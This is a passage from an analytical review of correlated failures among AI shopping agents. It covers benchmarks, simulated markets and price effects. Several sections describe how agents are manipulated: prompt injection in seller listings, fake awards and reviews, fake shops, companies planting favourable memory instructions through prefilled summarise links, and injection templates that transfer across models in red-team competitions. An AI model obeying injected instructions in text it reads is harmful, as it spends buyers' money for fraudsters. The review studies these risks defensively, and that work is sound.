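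The correlation of 0.65 is probably too high as an estimate of ρ, because errors in the human ratings add to it. If the person who rated a résumé was too generous, every model appears too harsh. If the human's errors were as large as the models' and all the errors were independent, this calculation would still give a correlation of 0.5.

In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were surely unsuitable, and any sensible firm would have rejected them. Still, the result shows that a market with many different models can behave quite unlike one with many independent judges.

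Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company, but it also appeared across companies. A buyer who asks a second company's agent to approve the gloves the first agent chose therefore gets less protection than two independent opinions would give.

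#### Why 60% agreement doesn't give ρ

The 60% applies only after both models have gone wrong. It doesn't show how often they go wrong together, which is what ρ measures. Suppose that two shopping agents each choose badly on 10% of requests and that, when both do, they choose the same bad product 60% of the time:

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Both choose badly | Both choose the same bad product |
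|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.3% |

All three rows are consistent with the 60% figure. A merchant who has to pay for refunds mainly cares about the middle column, while an honest competitor of the bad product's maker cares about the last column.

### Visa's test of shopping agents

A better test would have agents shop for products when the right choice is already known. In November 2026 the payments company Visa (2026) published such a test, covering 22 models from 12 developers. Each model made three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) explains that another AI agent played the customer and revealed only some of its needs at first. For instance, it might not mention that it needed a television with Dolby Vision and a 30-day return window. To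 pass, the model had to uncover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if nothing was suitable.

The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. About 54% of the failed attempts, or 23% of all attempts, still ended in a purchase, though some of those products may have suited the customer by luck. Asking questions seems to have mattered a lot. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Visa sells services for agent payments, which the benchmark helps to promote, but a failure rate this high doesn't obviously make that business look good.

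Visa's results show that a model's failures tend to repeat. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, a model would pass all three attempts at a task 18.7% of the time. The actual figure was 34.2%. Given the best and worst scores, differences in overall quality between the models could raise the figure to 31% at most, so some models must have been consistently better at some tasks than at others.

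These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the correlation between two attempts by the same model at the same task. Suppose that each combination of model and task has a fixed chance of success, and that the attempts are otherwise independent. The average of those chances is 0.572, and the average of their cubes is 0.342. The average of their squares must then lie between 0.406 and 0.442. The correlation is:

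(average square − 0.572²) / (0.572 × 0.428)

This gives a value between 0.32 and 0.47. It measures how strongly the result of one attempt predicts the result of the next when the same model repeats the same task, but nobody knows in advance how good the model is or how hard the task is.

The published averages don't show whether different models fail at the same tasks. A pass rate of 57.2% could mean that nearly all the models failed a few tasks, or that each model failed different ones. On the same assumptions, the average correlation between different models on one task can't be higher than about 0.47, but it could be close to zero.

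Anyone with the results for each task could check whether the models fail on the same ones. Two models that each fail 42.8% of the time would both fail on 18.3% of attempts if their failures were unrelated. Each percentage point above that adds about 0.04 to the correlation, so a joint failure rate of 25.7% would mean a correlation of 0.3. Roberts reports that Visa's website shows how each agent did on the 15 tasks, so this calculation may already be possible, though with so few tasks the result would be imprecise. It would also be useful to know whether the models that failed bought the same wrong television.

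### What the evidence supports about ρ

The correlation between different companies' agents is probably above zero, because their models share training data, overlook many of the same brands and make some of the same mistakes on tests. It is probably lower than the correlation between two agents on the same model, because models from different companies overlap less in their recommendations than one model does with itself. In a smaller test by Jack and colleagues, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.79 for pairs of models from the same company, compared with 0.29 across companies in the main test. I would not trust any specific number for the correlation between purchases.

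The ρ in the variance formula describes failures that rise and fall together over time, so even a good estimate from a test like Visa's wouldn't measure it. Suppose a million buyers use agents each week, about a tenth of them want televisions, and every agent fails on all television requests and no others. The agents' failures on a test would have a correlation of 1, but about 100,000 buyers would get the wrong television every week, give or take a few hundred. A test run once can't distinguish this steady failure from one that starts suddenly after a false page or a model update.

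Żatuchin's study is the only one of these with data from two dates. Brands' shares of recommendations in February and September had a rank correlation of 0.994, which suggests the preferences were very stable. But the study requested the same model versions both times, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a vendor replaces a model. Sampling two dates seven months apart would also miss a problem that lasted only a week in between.

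Research lacks a record of joint failures over time. To build one, researchers would need to give many agents the same requests every week, using sets of products where they know the best choice, and record which agents failed and what they bought instead. They could then see whether the agents' failure rates jump at the same time, and whether the jumps follow model updates, changes in search results or new listings. Even a year of weekly tests could miss a rare, severe joint failure.

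Giving the same requests to people would also help, because they too favor bestsellers and believe false reviews. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks, different LLMs' answers resemble each other much more than different people's answers do. We don't know whether the same is true of bad purchases. Without a human comparison, a positive ρ among agents doesn't show that delegation has made shoppers' mistakes more correlated.

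## Whether one trick works on many agents

Ordinary shopping tests show the mistakes that agents make when nobody is trying to mislead them. A seller or fraudster can try to mislead them in at least five ways, and each relies on something different that the agents have in common:

| Method | What goes wrong | What lets it work on many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wording | The agent gives confident or urgent claims too much weight | Models that respond to the same kind of language |
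| False reviews and credentials | The agent believes praise or certificates that it can't check | A listing that many agents read |
| Fake shops | The agent takes a copy of a retailer's website for the real one | Search results that lead many agents to the copy |
| Planted web pages | The agent treats a seller's own page as independent evidence | Sources that many agents consult |
| Prompt injection | The agent obeys an instruction in the text it reads | Models that can't reliably separate instructions from information |

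Whether persuasive wording or prompt injection works depends mainly on the model, while the success of fake shops and planted pages depends more on what the agent finds. People fall for many of these tricks too.

### A simulated market with 300 businesses

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, tested several of these methods in a simulated market where LLMs act for both buyers and sellers. In the larger version of the market, 100 agents shop for customers and 300 represent businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want two particular dishes and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches, writes to businesses, receives offers and pays for one. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other purchase is worth nothing.

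When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, customers' total benefit fell when the first search returned 100 results instead of three. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The manipulation test used six versions of a business's description. One was honest, and the others contained fake awards and certificates, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, a simple prompt injection, or a stronger injection built around a made-up emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually immune to all five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although with the strong injection Gemini sent the dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. GPT-4o and two small downloadable models,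 GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business, and ordinary persuasion also worked on them.

One bad listing could therefore have taken money from customers using models from OpenAI and Alibaba, while customers using Sonnet 4.5 lost nothing. Vulnerability also differed between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was much more resistant than its GPT-4o.

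#### The first offer usually wins

All the models were biased toward the first offer to arrive. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, and often accepted the second or third only 0% to 7% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

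They describe the bias toward early offers as an advantage for speed over quality, but the figures only compare early offers with late ones, not quick bad offers with slow good ones. Taking the first offer harms the customer only when the offers differ in quality. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the bias explains part of the loss from longer search results. An agent that writes to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

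A preference for the top of the search results was much less common. When shown three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each one about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the third on the list 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. A seller would have gained little from any of these four models by paying for the top position, but would have gained from every model in the test by replying fast.

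The tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 described earlier indicate that later models are better at resisting injection. They may not be better at waiting for a second offer, because developers train models against known attacks, and a quick reply from a restaurant isn't an attack. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation but took the first offer every time in some tests, so a model can be good at resisting manipulation without being good at waiting. The simulation is free to download, and anyone can use it to test current models. A marketplace could avoid the problem by holding all offers until a deadline and then delivering them together.

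### Nine models and a fake deal

In November, Manic (2026) reported on a simpler trick in *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. Nine AI models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus never bought it, but each of the other eight models did at least once.

If the models made equal numbers of trips, each made 684, and the eight that fell for the deal bought it on about 42% of trips on average. Zero purchases in 684 trips would be strong evidence that Opus resists this trick. If the trips were independent, a model with a true purchase rate of 0.44% would have a 95% chance of buying at least once in that many trips.

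The 42% average doesn't show how much the eight models other than Opus differ. If each buys the fake deal on about 42% of trips, switching among them wouldn't help. If three buy it nearly every time and five only rarely, the choice of model would matter a great deal. Under either pattern, dividing buyers equally among all nine models would leave 37% of them with the fake deal, while moving everyone to Opus would leave almost none. Relying on Opus alone is therefore the safer choice against this trick, but it would expose every buyer to any trick that does fool Opus.

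### Fake shops in assistants' answers

The clearest case outside the laboratory involving several providers is that of fake shops. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% made no comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands seemed to be the most affected.

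Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026) reports that the study covered 6,795 answers, which fits asking each assistant 15 questions about each of 151 brands. If so, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure from Podqi, over 18%, but it covers "fraudulent or invalid" websites and may include links that don't work.

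All three providers therefore had the same kind of problem in the same study, but their separate failure rates don't show how often they failed together. Suppose that Perplexity and ChatGPT each answered the same 2,265 questions. If their failures were unrelated, both would show a risky site on about 27 questions. If ChatGPT failed only where Perplexity also failed, the number would be about 180. If they also showed the same shop, one fraudster would be collecting money from both companies' users.

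The evidence from other reports is thinner. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported a June 2026 warning from the scam-checking service Ask Silver that fake shops were showing up in AI-generated answers. According to Landymore, ChatGPT had recommended sites that fraudsters built to steal banking details by cloning the defunct websites of well-known brands. iTech Post's *How Scammers Are Manipulating ChatGPT Shopping Results to Promote Fake Online Stores* (2026) lists expired or hijacked web addresses among the methods, since a new owner can benefit from an address's good reputation. A reporter for Tom's Guide lost $150 trying to buy a swimsuit after shopping with ChatGPT. A person made that purchase, so the human check meant to protect buyers also failed.

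Before Black Friday, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that scammers were using AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that agents often couldn't tell the difference. Focal News adds that the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites mimicking 60 brands, though that count doesn't show how many agents bought from them. In an article on the University of Virginia's website, Charles Henderson of the cybersecurity firm Coalfire says that the fraud is old and that what has changed is the cost of doing it on a large scale. Cheap copies matter for correlated mistakes because a fraudster can replace each site that a platform blocks.

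### Companies that plant instructions

Respectable businesses have also tried to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to plant a favourable instruction in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real companies, one of which sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

The instructions were in links behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told the assistant to remember the company favourably. If that worked, the assistant could favour the company weeks later in a conversation about something else. Free tools and website plugins make the method easy to copy.

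Microsoft saw attempts aimed at several companies' assistants, and the same method can target any assistant that accepts such links and keeps a memory. Microsoft doesn't report how often the attempts succeeded, only that their effect differed between assistants and changed over time as providers improved their protections. It could no longer reproduce some of the earlier behaviour.

The method also affects only people who click, and the biased advice might come months later, so it resembles a slowly growing bias more than a sudden mass failure. A false page high in the search results could mislead far more agents in one afternoon, without any click from the buyer.

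Businesses already plant instructions in many companies' assistants, and three companies' assistants have shown people risky shops. The hidden Hebrew command mentioned earlier also got past the defences of several AI browsers. None of these cases shows one trick making agents from several providers buy the same bad product at the same time. That could be because it hasn't happened, because so few purchases are fully delegated, or because no one would notice.

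### How often attacks transfer

Security competitions measure transfer directly, because the organisers can try an attack that worked on one model against the others. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran two large competitions with government institutes and AI developers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Attacks in outside material, such as web pages and documents, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A seller's listing is outside material, so the higher figure is the relevant one for shopping.

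The organisers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against others. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and the paper warns of "correlated failures across different AI systems". One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 45% to 58% of the tested goals on three Google models and for 33% on each of two other models, one from Cohere and one from Meta.

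*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise transfer rates from the second competition. The competition tested only attacks placed in outside material, and most also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer, as a dishonest seller would want. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than in 2025, but the drop doesn't measure progress because the attackers had a harder task and the organisers counted attempts differently.

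Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% | more than 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | more than 10%, except on Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
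| Qwen3 VL 235B | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

Attacks that beat the strongest model usually beat the others too, while attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. The rates of 44% to 81% are high given that an attack doesn't always work twice, even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, repeating an attack on the model it had originally beaten worked at least 50% of the time. An attack that beat Opus was therefore about as likely to work on a competitor's model as a typical attack was to work again on the model it had originally beaten.

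Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Using a diverse set of models therefore doesn't always protect against one person with a single template.

These rates probably overstate the danger to shoppers. Unlike a typical seller, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could also adapt an idea from one model to the next, so some attacks may have transferred because participants had already refined them on several models. Only some scenarios involved online shopping. Only 44 attacks had beaten Opus, so a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the attacks were independent.

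Still, as the earlier break-even example with fifty small models showed, transfer could fall a long way and remain useful to an attacker.

#### From transfer rates to a correlation

A high transfer rate doesn't imply a high correlation. Let *a* be the chance that an attack beats model A, *b* the chance that it beats model B, and *t* the share of the attacks that beat A that also beat B. Across attacks, the correlation between the two models' failures is:

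ρ = *a*(*t* − *b*) / √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)]

In the competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 (A) and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro (B). If *t* is between 44% and 81%, ρ is between 0.09 and 0.18. Even if every attack that beat Opus also beat Gemini, ρ would be only 0.23, because many attacks that fail against Opus succeed against Gemini. Two equally weak models can be much more correlated. If 5% of attacks beat each model, and half of the attacks that beat one also beat the other, ρ is 0.47.

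This calculation is rough because it combines rates from the competition with rates from the rerun and treats the participants' attempts as typical attacks. It also describes how results vary from attack to attack rather than from week to week. The number of buyers who fail in the same week also depends on how many listings carry the same attack.

### What better models leave behind

Some newer models resist transferred attacks much better. In the rerun, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But general ability doesn't predict resistance well. Across the models in the 2026 competition, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.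 Training aimed at security seems to matter more than general ability, so more capable models won't necessarily be safer to shop with.

As models improve, it is likely that fewer tricks will work and that the remaining ones will work on many models. Gemini 3 Pro's results are consistent with this, since 16% of all the attacks worked on it, compared with at least 44% of those that had worked on Opus 4.5. High transfer rates to the weakest models are less informative, because about half of all the attacks worked on each of Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier anyway.

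The remaining attacks are also easier to find than a 0.5% success rate suggests. At that rate, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success on Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes on every model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For someone with an automated attacker, 200 attempts may be little effort for an attack that also works on most other models. Developers have since released stronger models, which may take far more attempts to attack, but the tests described earlier didn't show whether the remaining attacks still work on as many other models.

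Training against injection does little to protect agents from false facts, but Opus's perfect score on the fake deal suggests that a good model can spot a deception when the offer itself looks wrong. An accurate copy of a shop may contain nothing that looks wrong. The agent then needs outside information, such as who registered the website and when, and a fraudster can make some of that look right by buying an old web address.

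## What correlated buying does to prices and market shares

Agents that run on the same model share its preferences as well as its weaknesses. Those preferences affect which sellers sell more and what they can charge, even if nobody tries to trick an agent.

### Three models in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured these tastes in a simulated shop called ACES. A model receives a picture of a page showing eight products copied from Amazon listings, in two rows of four. It is asked to choose something good for a typical person, and puts one product in the basket. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, shuffling the products' positions, and counted how often each model chose each product. If agents made every purchase, these frequencies would be market shares.

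Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The agents never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. These staplers could still sell, because a real buyer might ask for the cheapest one or a particular colour.

In a second experiment, the researchers also randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a logit model, which gives each product a score U. The score adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for everything else about the product. The chance that the agent chooses product j is:

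P(j) = e^U(j) / (e^U(1) + … + e^U(8))

If eight identical products filled the page, each would get 12.5% of sales from an agent that ignored position. The fitted models give very different results:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Equal mix of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
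| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% | 30% |

Mixing the models mostly cancels out their preferences for particular columns, because those preferences differ. It doesn't cancel the preference for the top row, which all three models share and which still gets 70% of sales. (Affonso used these measurements to set the position bias in the simulation described earlier.)

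The models also responded to labels in the same direction. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised that to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect, and position still mattered when they received a plain list of product data instead of a picture. When also told to prioritise price, the models became at least three times as sensitive to it, so buyers can change the outcome a lot by stating what they want.

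#### Missed bargains

Allouah and colleagues also gave the models eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. Choosing at random would miss that listing 87.5% of the time.

| How often the model missed the best listing | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
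| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some models identified the cheaper listing but attributed its price to a display error or stated a preference for the standard price. Allouah and colleagues conclude that sellers can't rely on small price cuts to get an agent to choose their product. But the results for the three newest models suggest that a seller of identical goods who cut the price by 1% would take over 90% of the sales. The effect of ratings is less predictable, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on ratings than the older Sonnet 3.7.

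#### Rewriting a listing

In another test, GPT-4.1 acted for a seller and rewrote the title of one product of each kind. It could see how often the buying agent chose each competing product, and it was told not to invent features. The retitled products gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share when the buying agent was Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 when it was GPT-4.1 and 4.8 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

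The change was statistically significant in six of the 24 combinations of model and product type. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover. Part of the benefit depended on which model was buying. A mouse pad title based on GPT-4.1's choices gained 21.8 points with that model, 5.3 with Claude and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini. If each model made a third of the purchases, the overall gain would be 9.7 points.

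Evidence on newer models is limited. In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) report the same broad patterns for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro, but give no figures. In a separate experiment, described in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) also found that prices, ratings and persuasive messages substantially shift agents' choices. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may no longer hold.

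### When a vendor updates the model

During the ACES study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When the researchers repeated their tests with the same products, the Fitbit Versa's market share had fallen by about 25 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine's by about 26. Angel Soft replaced Cottonelle as the most popular toilet paper. The preview's slight bias towards the bottom row of the page had also become a bias towards the top row.

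Allouah and colleagues compare such an update to a demand shock, a sudden change in what buyers want that comes from outside the market. None of the sellers had changed anything.

Suppose a million people use AI models to buy a watch each week. One model serves 60% of them and picks a certain watch 45% of the time, while two other models serve the rest and each pick it 25% of the time. The watch's market share is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 25% = 37%. If an update lowers the first model's rate to 25%, the maker immediately loses 120,000 of its 370,000 weekly sales, about a third. By comparison, if buyers' choices were otherwise independent, the standard deviation of weekly sales would be only about 470.

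The size of the loss depends on how many buyers use the updated model:

| Buyers using the updated model | Watch's share before | Share after | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 25% | 7% |
| 33% | 32% | 25% | 21% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 32% |
| 100% | 45% | 25% | 44% |

Buyers might hardly notice, since the other watches may be just as good. But the maker is left with unsold stock, and its competitors may not have enough watches to meet the extra demand. A gradual release would give sellers some warning. They would still need to monitor smaller changes, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row also grew between August and September 2025, while the other two models barely changed.

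### How much more a favoured seller can charge

The logit model can express each advantage as a price increase that would leave the product's chance of being chosen unchanged:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

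The largest figures are probably unreliable. The experiment multiplied each price by a random factor that was rarely as high as 2, so the estimate that a label is worth a doubling of price is an extrapolation.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* used a more direct method. The researchers showed an agent two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of wording, the agent chose that product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to reduce this to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the wording.

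These premiums are much smaller than those from ACES, partly because a nearly identical, cheaper product was next to the favoured one. In most shops the alternatives are less similar, so sellers may be able to charge higher premiums.

A seller favoured by a model gains from raising its price only if enough buyers use that model. Suppose two sellers offer identical gloves that cost $80 to make, and the competitor charges $100. Agents using one model will pay the favoured seller up to $120, while all other buyers choose the cheaper pair and split evenly when prices are equal. If the model serves a share *s* of buyers, the favoured seller earns 40*s* per buyer in the market by charging $120, or 20 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)/2] by charging $100. The higher price is more profitable when *s* is above one third. Below that share, the bias brings the seller extra sales but doesn't raise its price.

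### Why well-known brands benefit

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much a familiar brand name affects AI models' recommendations. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. Each list had one real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones. All three models recommended the real brand in every one of 670 trials.

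Using models from several companies would therefore not help a new brand that offers the same product at the same price. The preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person with no other information might also trust a familiar name. The test doesn't show how the models choose between two famous brands.

In head-to-head comparisons, a small difference in price or rating offset the brand advantage. The unknown brand won half the time when its price was 7.3% lower or its rating was 0.075 stars higher. Those figures are interpolated between the results for identical products and for the smallest difference tested, and they average over models that behaved very differently. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and only 22% with Claude. A smaller test with cables and batteries gave broadly similar results.

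The new brand could also win with false claims. Marketing text that cited invented clinical evidence was worth about as much as a 15.3% discount. Chu and Hou then let more and more of the nine invented brands use such text:

| Brands using the text | Known brand's share of recommendations | Average share for each brand using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
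| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first brand to use the text takes most of the market. When all nine use it, the text no longer distinguishes them, and the models mostly return to the known brand, which almost regains its monopoly. Each unknown brand still has a reason to keep making false claims, because those that stopped received no recommendations in the tests.

### What happens when every agent values a product the same way

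People value the same product differently, so sales usually fall gradually as its price rises. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) argues that agents may make demand more uniform because LLMs tend to reproduce average preferences. Giving agents detailed profiles of their users could restore some variety. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure demand in a real market.

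Uniform demand could raise or lower prices. Suppose one seller has the only suitable ski gloves and, for simplicity, they cost nothing to make. Buyers value them at anything from $40 to $100, spread evenly:

| The most that agents will pay | Seller's most profitable price | Buyers who get gloves | Average gain per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each buyer's own value | $50 | 83% | $20.80 |
| $70 for everyone | $70 | 100% | $0 |
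| $45 for everyone | $45 | 100% | $25 |

If every agent uses the average value of $70, the seller can charge $70. The buyers gain nothing on average, and half of them pay more than the gloves are worth to them. If every agent undervalues the gloves at $45, the seller has to cut the price, and buyers do better than they would with accurate agents. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 paper by Dai and Koh, which similarly shows that distorted choices can lower prices enough to benefit consumers even after counting the agents' mistakes.

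When sellers compete, agents that reliably buy the cheaper of two identical products push sellers to cut prices. Uniform agents are therefore most dangerous to buyers when one seller has something the agents treat as unique, such as a patent, a famous name or an "Overall Pick" label.

#### When agents want the same scarce item

A seller can usually make more gloves, but the number of flats on a street is fixed. Suppose 100 tenants want 100 equally good flats, and each tenant's agent applies for one flat a day. If the agents choose at random, about 63 flats receive an application on the first day, so about 63 tenants find a home. If every agent ranks the flats in the same order, all 100 apply for the same flat and 99 are rejected. Only one tenant finds a home each day, so it takes 100 days to house everyone.

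Hadfield and Koh raise this kind of congestion as an open question. Agents make searching easier, but crowding could cancel out that benefit. If rents can change, a landlord who receives 100 applications may also raise the rent, while equally good flats further down the list stand empty.

Choosing at random among equally good options would solve the problem in this example, but not if the agents all overrated the same flat. Agents that know more about their users might also make more varied choices, but Hadfield and Koh describe a limit to that. In a model by Liang (2025), AI stand-ins search for partners on people's behalf. When enough personal traits matter, even small errors in representing someone make an unlimited AI search worse than meeting two people in person.

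### When AI softens price competition

Even an agent with no biases can change prices, because sellers adjust to how it chooses. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, by Guo, Xu and Zhang, analyses this with three products, A, B and C, ranked from highest to lowest quality. A customer who values each unit of quality at θ gains θ × quality − price from a purchase.

Without AI, customers see only two of the three products, the ones that the shop stocks. They also give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs proportionally more between the two products. In the model's equilibrium this is always price, so they count only a fraction δ of each product's quality. An AI assistant finds the two products that are best for the customer, who then compares them with the same excessive focus on price. An AI agent selects the best of all three, and the customer approves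 the purchase.

For example, let the qualities be 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, let θ be spread evenly from 0 to 2, and let δ be 0.7. The model then gives:

| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Average gain per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, shop stocks A and C | 1.47 | | 0.15 | 1.21 |
| No AI, shop stocks A and B | 0.82 | 0.25 | | 1.75 |
| Assistant shows two of the three | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.77 |
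| Agent chooses from all three | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

Delegation makes customers better off if the shop used to stock A and C, and worse off if it used to stock A and B. The agent adds a third competitor, which lowers prices, but it also gives quality its full weight, which lets sellers of better products charge more. If the shop stocked A and C, the agent adds B, which is a much closer substitute for each of them than they are for each other, so prices fall. If the shop stocked A and B, adding the low-quality C does little to lower prices, and prices rise because customers no longer focus too much on price.

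The assistant lowers prices in this example, but with different numbers it can raise them. It shows B next to A for customers who value quality highly, and next to C for those who don't. B has to charge everyone the same price. If cutting that price to win customers from C would lose too much revenue from the first group, B gives up on the second group and charges more. A then faces less competition and can raise its price too. Customers sometimes gain overall despite the higher prices, because some trade up to A and others who previously bought nothing now buy C.

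An assistant can also leave a customer worse off even when it ranks every product correctly. Suppose B's quality is only 0.7, the shop stocks A and C, and a customer has a θ of 0.96. Without AI, the customer buys A and gains 0.93. With the assistant, A becomes cheaper and the customer would gain 1.10 by buying it, but its price looks high next to B's. The customer switches to B and gains only 0.59. Guo, Xu and Zhang call this the alignment paradox. In this case it affects only about 1% of customers, and customers as a whole still gain.

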